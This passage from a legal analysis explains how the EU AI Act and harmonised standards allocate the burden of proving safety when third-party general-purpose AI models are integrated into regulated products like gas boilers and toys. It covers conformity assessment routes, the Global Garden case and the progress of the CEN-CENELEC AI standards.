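# How the presumption of conformity shifts the safety burden when general-purpose AI models are built into regulated products

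## Background: EU product safety law and where AI models fit

In the European Union, a company may sell a toy, a lift, a gas boiler or a medical device only if the product meets the safety requirements that EU law sets for its type. Most of these laws share one design, the New Legislative Framework (NLF), in which the law states what a safe product must achieve and technical standards supply the detail. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, extends that design to AI systems that lawmakers regard as high-risk, including some that form part of regulated products. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the Act's classification rules and the dates from which they apply.

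### Who does what under the New Legislative Framework

The EU legislature sets essential requirements, which are binding safety outcomes, but does not prescribe how to achieve them. For example, a boiler must not let a dangerous quantity of combustion gases into the room. Engineers on the committees of standards bodies, chiefly the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, decide how to measure those gases and under what conditions. A harmonised standard is one that these bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise.

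The manufacturer has to establish that its product complies, a step called conformity assessment. A 2008 EU decision sets out eight procedures for this, called modules and lettered A to H, and lawmakers choose among them for each kind of product. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), module A is meant for simple products that pose little risk. In its basic form, the manufacturer checks its own design and production without outside involvement. Under module B, a notified body examines the design, and a further module then covers production. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out outside assessments. Modules G and H involve a notified body in both phases. Some laws attach a condition to module A. For example, a toy maker may in certain cases assess its own product,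 but only if it has applied cited harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements.

After the assessment, the manufacturer affixes the CE marking. According to *The Blue Guide* (2024), a set of European Commission slides on EU product rules, the marking is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product conforms to all the essential requirements, and nobody else may affix it. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale, using methods that range from reviewing paperwork to laboratory examination. A product under basic module A may therefore reach its first customer without any official or outside laboratory having seen it.

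EU lawmakers used to write the technical detail of product rules themselves, a method the European Commission calls the "Old Approach" in *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2016* (2016). It was slow because governments had to agree on dimensions and test procedures product by product. In 1985 they adopted the New Approach, which limited legislation to essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. A 2008 reform added common rules on notified bodies, conformity assessment and the CE marking, and gave the framework its present name, the New Legislative Framework. Lawmakers replaced many of its market surveillance rules in 2019.

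### What the AI Act copies and what it adds

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) openly borrows this structure. Recital 9 states that the rules for high-risk AI should be consistent with the NLF, and names the NLF's three main acts. The company that puts a high-risk AI system on the market takes the manufacturer's role. It must meet requirements on risk management, training data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It assesses conformity, with or without a notified body, and affixes the CE marking. As in the NLF, the requirements are stated as outcomes. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. Unlike ordinary product law, the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so biased outputs count as a risk alongside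 physical injury.

General-purpose AI models were harder to fit into this scheme because a single model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different systems. Nobody can tell from the model alone whether it will be used to sort holiday photographs or control a burner. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk. Parliament and the Council of member states then added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's research service recounts in *AI Act* (2025). The resulting law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The chapter on models has applied since 2 August 2025, well ahead of the rules for high-risk systems.

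### A model, a system and three companies

A gas boiler with a talking control panel illustrates the roles of model provider, integrator and deployer. The model provider is the software company that trains a large language model and sells access to it. The integrator is the boiler manufacturer, which connects the model to a microphone, a screen, temperature sensors and the heating controls, writes the instructions that steer the model's answers, and sells the boiler under its own name. The manufacturer is legally responsible for the finished product. A hotel that runs the boiler in its basement is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its work. A family with the same boiler at home is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

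The language model is only one part of the boiler's AI system. Under recital 97 of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model is an essential component of an AI system but not a system on its own, since it needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. The model can run in a distant data centre and connect to the boiler over the internet. The European Commission states that a system supplied as a remote service, an add-on or a software update can be high-risk, just as an embedded one can.

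The Act's terms are easy to confuse. The official definitions, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 3*, use "provider" for both the company that markets a model and the company that markets a system. A company that integrates a model into a system is a "downstream provider", even if it trained the model itself. A "general-purpose AI system" is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes, as a chat assistant can.

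The two companies also generally answer to different regulators. The Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems that other companies build on them. If one corporate group makes both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office also supervises the system, though the European Union's amending regulation makes exceptions, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor.

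### Two routes to high-risk status

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Mondaq, a legal news service, lists the annex's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Software that sorts job applications is a typical example. A system on the list can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its provider must document that judgement and register the system.

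Whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Sellers of general-purpose systems could therefore try to avoid the high-risk rules by describing their product vaguely and leaving the risky uses to customers. The European Commission tries to prevent this in its draft guidelines, under which a system qualifies as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples and marketing promote it. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether this reading is correct.

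An AI system in a regulated product is classified as high-risk by the second route, Article 6(1) together with Annex I, which lists EU product laws, if it meets two conditions. First, the AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or must itself be such a product. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product.

"Safety component" therefore carries a lot of weight, and the 2026 amendment reworked it. The definition has two alternative limbs. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, which now means that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property, whatever its purpose. Three new paragraphs in Article 6 then adjust the edges:

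- Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if its only use is for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Under Article 6(1b), such a system is a safety component after all if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
- Under Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the second condition if it needs third-party assessment solely because of other risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health or safety.

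Whether an AI system in the boiler is a safety component depends on what its failure could cause. If the language model only plans heating times around the household's habits, a failure will usually mean a cold evening or a higher bill, and the European Commission gives a nearly identical case as an example of a system that is not a safety component. A system that adjusts combustion to save gas is also meant to improve efficiency, but it is a safety component if the boiler's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. By the same reasoning, the Commission counts software that times lift doors for speed as a safety component because it can injure someone, but excludes a music recommender in a toy.

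Article 6(1b) reverses much of the exemption in Article 6(1a), though perhaps not all of it. The definition covers danger to persons "or property", while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose the heating planner fails in January while the family is away, and the pipes freeze and burst. The definition alone seems to cover that failure, but Article 6(1a) seems to exempt the planner as a convenience feature, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly reverse that exemption. Recital 7 of the amending regulation still mentions property, which favours the wider reading that Article 6(1b) covers danger to property too. Both readings are defensible, and the courts have had no occasion to choose between them because the rules do not apply yet.

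The two limbs also call for different evidence. For the safety-function limb, an authority can read the integrator's instructions and sales material. For the failure limb, the draft guidelines point to the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail and with what effects. Failure includes wrong outputs, late outputs and gradual drift in performance, as long as the danger is more than theoretical. A boiler manufacturer that already knows how its valves fail now also needs to know how someone else's language model fails to decide whether its product is high-risk. Alternatively, it can design the boiler so that no output of the model can do harm.

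An AI system can meet the second condition and be high-risk without a notified body inspecting it. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. The Commission's draft still counts those products as requiring third-party assessment, so the AI inside them can be high-risk. But under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer can still self-assess if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A toy maker may be able to do this, but a manufacturer of mass-produced gas boilers cannot, because the law on gas appliances requires a notified body in every case.

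### Section A and Section B

The two sections of Annex I lead to very different duties. Section A now covers eleven areas of NLF legislation, including toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to a high-risk system in one of these products, and the manufacturer addresses them in the conformity assessment that its product law already requires, so one procedure and one CE marking cover both laws.

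Section B lists laws on sectors such as cars, aircraft, trains and ships, and since July 2026 also machinery. The Act's high-risk requirements do not bind manufacturers in these sectors directly. Apart from the classification rule in Article 6(1) and a few provisions on matters such as real-world testing, the Act mainly requires the Commission to reflect those requirements when it makes rules under each sector's own law. Manufacturers' AI duties will therefore come from their sector's rules, once the Commission has written them.

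The direct duties may shrink even in Section A. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. Until those rules exist, a boiler or toy manufacturer cannot know exactly which of the Act's requirements it will have to meet separately.

### When the rules apply

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The amended dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. In the amending regulation, the European Union justified the delay by citing late standards and member states that had not set up their authorities in time.

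If a manufacturer lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A boiler that first reaches the shops in July 2028 could stay on sale for years under the old rules. Neither the transitional article nor the recital that explains it covers what happens if the model provider replaces the language model that an otherwise unchanged boiler uses.

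That case is awkward because the framework requires the company whose name is on the product to show that it is safe. The boiler manufacturer can test its burner, valves and flue, but the language model comes from another company, which did not train or test it for any particular boiler and can change it later. This raises the question of who must show that a product is safe when another company made and tested its most important part.

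## What the presumption of conformity does in law

The manufacturer starts with the burden of showing that its product is safe, and the presumption of conformity lightens that burden in two ways. First, if a product follows a cited standard, an authority that thinks the product breaks the law has to show why. Second, in some sectors, a manufacturer that has applied standards in full may assess its own product instead of using the notified body it would otherwise need. The two effects have different conditions, and a standard can have the first without the second.

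### From the Commission's request to citation

A standard gains legal effect only at the end of a long procedure, which the Commission starts with a standardisation request. The request specifies the legal provisions that need support, the target dates and the type of document expected (Bisconti and Galisai, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, 2026). For the AI Act, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, does the technical work. National delegations prepare the drafts and choose verbs carefully, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. A company can therefore ignore a "should" and still conform.

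Annex Z, the part of the draft that matters most for the presumption, matches clauses of the standard to provisions of the law. Independent consultants appointed by the European Commission check whether the match is sound. The national standards bodies then comment and vote on the text. The Commission says its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers but take no part in the drafting. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission reviews its substance against the Act and, if satisfied, has the standard's reference published in the Official Journal.

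Until that last step, even a harmonised standard has no special legal status. Adam Leon Smith remarks in a newsletter article, *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, that the standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". Months or even years can pass between a standard's publication and its citation, and a company that follows it in the meantime has no presumption to rely on.

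### What each manufacturer has to prove

Suppose two companies sell boilers in which an AI system adjusts combustion, and a cited standard covers the AI Act's accuracy requirement. One company follows the standard, while the other has devised its own tests. Article 11, as the European Union amended it in 2026, requires both to compile technical documentation demonstrating that their systems comply, so the presumption excuses neither company from testing.

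The first company has to show in its file that the boiler meets the standard, by recording which tests it ran, under what conditions and with what results. It does not have to argue that those tests are a fair measure of "appropriate" accuracy, because the people who drafted and reviewed the standard dealt with that. The second company has to supply both the results and that argument. It may draw on international standards, national rules or its own specifications, but, as Adam Leon Smith points out, it must then document how they connect to the legal requirements.

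The leading case on what an authority must show is *GGP Italy v Commission* (2017), often called Global Garden. The General Court, the EU's lower court, had to decide which of two versions of a standard applied to an electric lawn mower. In 2013, Latvia's consumer authority obtained examples of the mower, made by Global Garden Products Italy, and a Slovenian laboratory measured 87 mm between the blade and the rear wall of its housing. The 2010 version of the standard required at least 120 mm, while the 2006 version, which the mower followed, set no precise minimum. The law itself required only that guards be at "an adequate distance from the danger zone".

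The Commission sided with Latvia in June 2015. It reasoned that the 2006 version had lost its effect in December 2009, when a new machinery directive replaced the old one, because it had cited that version only under the old directive. The Court disagreed, finding that the citation had never been repealed and so remained valid until CENELEC withdrew the 2006 version on 1 September 2013. The manufacturer said it had stopped making the mower by then.

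The presumption therefore applied. The Court explained that Latvia and the Commission could still have acted against the mower, but they would have had to prove that it failed the essential requirements. The Commission had shown only that the mower did not meet the newer standard, and in January 2017 the Court annulled the Commission's decision without finding that 87 mm was a safe distance.

To act against the first boiler company, an authority therefore needs evidence about the boiler, such as measurements showing that the AI system lets carbon monoxide build up in ordinary use. The authority can start its case against the second company with the company's documentation. If that does not demonstrate sufficient accuracy, the company has failed to meet Article 11, whether or not the boiler is dangerous. The first company can also lose its advantage if its records do not show that it followed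 the standard.

Not following a harmonised standard is not in itself an infringement, since the General Court described such standards as only one way to show compliance. It is less clear how far an authority may still judge a product against the standard. Latvia argued that a manufacturer using another method had to reach at least the same degree of safety. The Court did not need to rule on that, because the mower already had a presumption of conformity. If Latvia was right, manufacturers who choose not to use a standard must still match the level of safety it sets.

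The weight the presumption should carry is also disputed. *Myths and reality of the presumption of conformity*, a paper from the industry association Orgalim, objects that the Commission treats the presumption as a public liability of its own, when it is merely a means of getting products accepted on national markets. Orgalim cites Global Garden in support, and the Court did stress in that case that standards make selling across the EU easier. But the Court also classed citation as a legal act that companies can challenge in court, and in *James Elliott* (2016) the Court of Justice had already treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the Commission has good reason to read a text closely before giving it that status.

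### How far the presumption extends

Article 40(1) of the AI Act gives the presumption to products that conform to cited standards "or parts thereof", but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (amended text, published by ai-act-law.eu as *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). If the boiler company applies a cited standard on event logs, its product is presumed to meet the record-keeping requirements, but the company must still prove that it meets the others, including human oversight, as its competitor does.

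Annex Z therefore deserves as much attention as the technical clauses. Bisconti and Galisai want it to trace each clause to a legal provision, and warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely. When a standard makes other standards indispensable to its own requirements, a company must follow those too. The drafters of EN 18286, which covers quality management, deliberately avoided this.

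Another limit in Article 40(1) matters more for a product built on someone else's model. The article covers both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but each has its own set of duties. A model provider that follows a cited standard for models gets a presumption of conformity only with the obligations of model providers. This does not directly help the boiler company, which must meet the separate requirements for high-risk systems.

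A new Article 42(3) gives companies a separate way to show compliance on cybersecurity. A high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. The company then doesn't need an AI cybersecurity standard to show compliance, although it may still need one if it wants to assess its own product.

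### When the product or the standard is at fault

If an authority suspects that a high-risk system endangers people, it first evaluates the system. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 79*, it can then order corrective action, including withdrawal or recall. If the company does not comply, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system and must notify the other member states. For regulated products such as boilers and toys, the product law's own procedure applies instead if it gives equivalent protection.

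When the authority notifies the others, it must say what kind of failure it has found. The grounds listed in *Article 79* include a system's failure to meet the high-risk requirements and, separately, "shortcomings in the harmonised standards" that gave rise to the presumption. The second ground has wider consequences, because if the standard's test misses a dangerous condition, every boiler that passed it is in doubt, whereas a defective sensor in one boiler is a problem with one manufacturer.

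Other member states or the Commission can object to the national measure, which triggers the safeguard procedure in Article 81 of the AI Act. The Commission consults both sides and decides whether the measure is justified. If it is, all member states must restrict the system; otherwise, the first state must withdraw its measure. Latvia's complaint about the mower went through the machinery version of this procedure. The laboratory's report reached Latvia in October 2013, and the Commission decided in June 2015. The Court annulled that decision in January 2017, more than three years after the manufacturer said production had ended.

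If the standard is at fault, the formal objection procedure in Article 11 of the EU's standardisation regulation applies. A member state can also start that procedure without first finding a bad product. The Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A restriction removes the presumption for the affected part of the standard, including for companies that had relied on it in good faith.

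Under Article 82 of the AI Act, an authority can require action against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. The law on gas appliances contains a similar power. An authority that can show that a boiler is dangerous therefore does not have to prove that the boiler company failed to follow the standard correctly.

*Article 41* allows the European Commission to write substitutes, called common specifications, if suitable standards do not arrive. It sets two conditions. First, the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. Second, the Commission must not have cited standards for the requirements concerned, nor expect to do so within a reasonable period. The remedy for an inadequate cited standard is therefore a formal objection, at least until the Commission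 has withdrawn the citation.

Common specifications give the same presumption as cited standards, but a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is "at least equivalent". Latvia wanted to apply this test to the lawn mower, but Article 40 sets no such test for standards. A recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces under *Article 41* calls common specifications an "exceptional fall back solution". The Commission must repeal a common specification once it cites a standard on the same requirement. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that officials had no plans to write any common specifications for high-risk AI at that stage.

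### Who may read the standards

Anyone challenging a presumption of conformity needs to know what the standard requires, but standards bodies have traditionally sold their texts. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, including some on toy safety, and sued when it refused. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in their favour in Case C-588/21 P. According to the journal article *Is it really all about the money*, the Court reasoned that such standards form part of EU law, so the public must have free access to them. National standards bodies then set up access platforms, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*.

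The Court applied similar reasoning to international standards in April 2026. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation wanted to check whether filter cigarettes met EU emission limits. Manufacturers measure these emissions using methods in ISO standards. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), people must have free access to standards referred to in a health directive such as the one setting these limits, and the EU must bear the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and noted that the Court had left copyright protection untouched.

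The scope of these rulings matters for AI because European committees can adopt international standards in full. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, are contesting the disclosure of their texts. In *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), they allege that the Commission failed to consult them or to assess whether the public interest in harmonised standards extends to international ones.

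People who can read a standard can't necessarily see the evidence that a product meets it. A parent may read which tests a toy should pass, but the manufacturer keeps its results in technical documentation, which it has to show to authorities but not to customers. Outsiders can therefore criticise the test more easily than they can check whether the toy passed it.

### When a manufacturer may assess itself

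Standards also affect who examines a product before sale. Toys are the clearest example. A manufacturer that fully applies the cited standards can assess the toy itself under module A. A notified body must examine the design if a standard is missing, if the manufacturer has followed one only in part, or if the Commission has cited one with a restriction.

A child's ride-on car might have a camera and an AI system, built on another company's model, that brakes when it recognises an obstacle. The system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent collisions. Under the amended Article 43(3), the toy company can still self-assess only if, besides the toy standards, it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications "covering all requirements" that the AI Act sets for high-risk systems.

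Those requirements fill seven articles of the Act. If cited standards cover only six, the company gets a presumption of conformity for those six but cannot use the self-assessment route. Without a standard for human oversight, for example, the ride-on car must go to a notified body, however good the company's own evidence on oversight is.

The wording may also cause trouble after the main standards arrive. The Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, but the European Commission does not list it separately among the ten areas in which it has requested AI standards. Unless one of the other standards covers documentation, a strict authority could say that coverage is incomplete. A company might instead argue that standards the Commission has not cited are enough, since the third subparagraph of Article 43(3) mentions harmonised standards without requiring citation. Authorities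 are unlikely to accept this, because the company would be avoiding outside examination by relying on a standard that gives no presumption of conformity.

The first subparagraph requires an assessment of the company's quality management system and applies parts of Annex VII, which describes the work of a notified body. The text could be clearer, but the more convincing reading is that the Annex VII steps apply only when a notified body is already involved. Read alone, the first subparagraph would require an outside auditor in every case. However, the third subparagraph preserves the self-assessment option, and recital 20 of the European Union's amending regulation confirms that companies can keep relying on standards for both laws.

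The Article 43(3) option will seldom matter for radio equipment, a second apparent example. Under the EU's radio equipment directive, manufacturers can always assess for themselves whether a device meets the health and safety requirements. They need a notified body only for certain other requirements, chiefly efficient use of the radio spectrum, and only if they have not fully applied cited standards. Under Article 6(1c), outside assessment on such grounds does not count, so AI in most radio equipment will not be high-risk on account of that directive. Requirements on access to emergency services, which apply to some devices, might be an exception.

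Toy law makes the choice of route depend on standards, but few other Section A laws do. The law on recreational craft has a narrower version of this rule for some boats. The law on gas appliances has no such rule, and for medical devices the route depends on the device's risk class. Machinery has its own self-assessment rules and is no longer in Section A.

The ride-on car is high-risk because toy law requires a third-party assessment, even though its manufacturer may never undergo one. Recital 20 treats the requirement as a feature of the product's legal regime, which the manufacturer's choice of procedure does not alter. This goes against a more literal reading, under which a toy company that has applied every standard is not "required" to see a notified body, so its AI system should not be high-risk.

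Article 43(3) makes sense only on that reading. Its third subparagraph regulates self-assessment of products with high-risk AI, and there would be no such products if self-assessment removed the high-risk status. The literal reading would also let a toy company escape all the AI requirements by applying toy standards that might not cover AI. As the law stands, the company can avoid assessment by a notified body but must still meet the AI requirements.

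If the company cannot use the option, it needs a notified body competent to assess AI. The amended Act allows bodies that already assess toys or other Section A products to examine high-risk AI too, if the authorities have checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. Recital 18 limits this arrangement to 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The product rules apply from August 2028, so a body whose application is still pending then may be of little use to a toy company that needs an assessment soon.

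Standards also affect how biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, are assessed. A provider that has applied cited standards or common specifications can choose between internal control and a notified body, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* sets out. Without them, or if the provider has applied the standards only in part, Article 43(1) requires a notified body. A restricted citation has a milder effect than it does for toys. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the notified body is then needed only for the restricted part of the standard.

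For the other sensitive uses in Annex III, the assessment route does not depend on standards. A company that sells software for sorting job applications assesses it internally, whether it follows a cited standard, its own standard or none. Following a cited standard would still help the company in a dispute with an authority, but no outside examination is required either way.

### What a standard leaves unproved

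Under the presumption of conformity, a company that follows the standard must still prove that its product is safe by passing the standard's test, but it does not have to argue that the test is suitable. A product can pass even if the test is unsuitable. In the cigarette case, a Rotterdam court had found that the ISO method did not adequately account for smokers covering part of the filter. The tobacco directive prescribed that method, and the Court of Justice held that the foundation could not insist on another. Under the New Legislative Framework, by contrast, an authority may use a different test to show that a boiler is dangerous even if it passed the standard test.

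AI standards may leave companies more to prove than standards for guards and valves do. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can require a company to measure errors and manage risks, but cannot set one error rate that suits every sector. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. If they are right, the toy company could follow such a standard and still have to decide how often its car may fail to detect a wall. The presumption would cover the company's method, but the safety of the result would depend on the threshold it chose.

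Bisconti and Galisai nevertheless think, with good reason, that standards are necessary. Without them, every provider would invent its own proof, and every assessor would have to judge it from scratch with little basis for comparison. A shared test with known weaknesses can be better evidence than a private one whose weaknesses only the manufacturer knows, although whether the shared test is good enough depends on what it measures.

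The presumption of conformity comes closest to replacing outside proof in the case of the self-assessed ride-on car. No notified body has examined the car, and an authority that doubts its conformity must prove a failure. The Slovenian laboratory could check the mower's blade by measuring a distance, and another laboratory could repeat the measurement. But an AI system may miss an obstacle in one run and recognise it in the next, and the model behind it may have changed since the toy company ran its tests.

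## What the AI standards cover and who writes them

The maker of the ride-on car would gain most from standards on accuracy and robustness, which would describe how to test whether the car recognises an obstacle and whether it still does so in rain or poor light. Neither has been published. The first standard the Commission has cited under the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, or how a company organises, checks and records its work.

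### Ten areas, all about systems

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and issued a new request in June 2025 to match the final text. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas: risk management, the quality of datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

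All ten requested standards concern high-risk AI systems, so they are for companies that market finished systems, including integrators. The Commission requested no standards on the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, although Article 40(1) would give such standards legal effect too. Those companies have a code of practice to work from.

JTC 21 has existed since June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who work in groups. One group drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Another drafts a multi-part "trustworthiness framework" that covers transparency, accuracy and robustness.

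Under the request, the experts could adopt an existing ISO or IEC standard only if it fit the Act's purpose. The European Commission ruled out an obvious candidate for quality management, ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI. It told the European Ombudsman that ISO/IEC 42001 uses a different concept of risk and has a different objective from Article 17, the Act's provision on quality management. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse some of its procedures, since EN 18286 includes a table matching the clauses of the two standards, but its ISO certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

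The Commission also told the Ombudsman that its own staff would check the AI standards before citation, a job it has often left to outside consultants. In a rehearsal in February 2025, about a dozen officials read all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

### Where the drafts stand

The 2025 request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks later, even though CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays the previous September. They missed the deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures their technical boards adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them "for information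 and final comments". Each draft would still go to enquiry, the stage at which national bodies and interested parties comment on the full text. If the result was positive, the draft would skip the formal vote that normally follows. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

The drafts of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN's *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and CEN's *prEN 18229-1* on logging went to enquiry in May 2026. The logging draft reached that stage more than fifteen months late.

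JTC 21 also split the trustworthiness framework into more parts. In October 2025 the framework had two, one for logging, transparency and human oversight and the other for accuracy and robustness. Part 1 now covers only logging. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2 as "Transparency", while *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, still has the old title above a description of transparency. Accuracy and robustness are now Parts 4 and 5, and DIN's entries for them give 4 August 2026 as the start date of both projects.

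| Area requested | Main standard or draft | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In preparation, October 2025 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Entered enquiry 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German edition of the draft listed for January 2027 |
| Human oversight | Presumably Part 3 of EN 18229 | Formerly in Part 1 |
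| Accuracy | Part 4 of EN 18229 | Project began 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | Part 5 of EN 18229 | Project began 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Entered enquiry 7 May 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Separate standard | In preparation, October 2025 |

EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. At that pace, the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging would gain legal effect around May 2027, ahead of the December 2027 date for Annex III systems. An accuracy standard would have to enter enquiry by about August 2027 to be ready when the rules start to apply to boilers and toys a year later. However, the Commission's request, as adopted, expires before any of these dates, on 28 February 2027, and a standard is harmonised only if the standards bodies adopt it on the basis of a request. The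 Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue another.

### What following EN 18286 proves

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to enquiry, dates from October 2025. CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard apparently did not take the shortcut of skipping that vote. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and cited by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 on 14 October.

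In the enquiry draft, Annex ZA, the standard's version of Annex Z, lists three provisions as covered: Article 17(1), which sets out what a quality management system must contain; the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a company to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date; and Article 72, on monitoring products after sale. The published edition may differ in detail, so a company should check the annex there before relying on any entry.

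The draft's annex does not list as covered the Act's articles on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, or accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, because the Commission's request forbids a standard from claiming coverage of a legal requirement that another standard deals with. Article 17(1)(g) requires the quality management system to include a risk management system, and the annex lists that point as covered, but "subject to use of a risk management system compliant with Article 9". A boiler company can therefore follow every clause of EN 18286 and still have to prove that its risk management complies with Article 9.

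The annex also affects whether the toy company can assess its own car, because self-assessment depends on complete coverage. Although technical documentation is not among the ten areas, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover Article 11 fully in other standards, particularly the one on quality management. The draft claims to cover only the first sentence of Article 11. Another standard must cover the rest, including what the documentation must contain, before the toy company can safely say that its coverage is complete.

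EN 18286 may change a good deal for a company that has no quality system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* goes further, saying that the new standard "changes everything". The company must assign responsibility for the quality system to named roles, write test plans, control its documents, monitor its products in use, and have a procedure for reporting serious incidents, within ten days if someone has died. These measures make a dangerous product less likely, but they don't show that any particular product is safe.

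### The clause on suppliers

The draft of EN 18286 copies the Act's definition of "provider", which includes companies that develop general-purpose models. But the standard applies to organisations that provide AI systems, and all its requirements concern those systems. A model company could adopt it voluntarily, but would gain no presumption that it meets its duties as a model provider.

Clause 9.2, on the supply chain, is the important part for the boiler company. The company must set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor them and re-evaluate them. It must decide how to check that a supplied component meets requirements, and record those checks. It must also "ensure and document" that the component stays within the control of the company's own quality management system. The company remains responsible for the results of any work it outsources.

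The draft is much less strict about what the boiler company asks of the supplier. The company "should" tell the supplier how it will accept or reject the component, that it expects to hear about future vulnerabilities, and which checks it intends to make at the supplier's premises. These are only recommendations, so the company can conform without raising any of them. If it does ask and the supplier declines, the supplier has not breached EN 18286, and the boiler company has to find another way to check the model or use a different one.

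The draft is also weak on updates. The company must be able to identify each version of its own AI system, but the draft only recommends linking that version to the specific model inside it. The draft does require procedures for identifying changes to the system, "whether intended or unintended", and for reviewing their consequences. A boiler company must therefore notice when its supplier replaces the model, but it would struggle to do so without a record of which model it tested.

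### Whether Article 40 reaches Article 17

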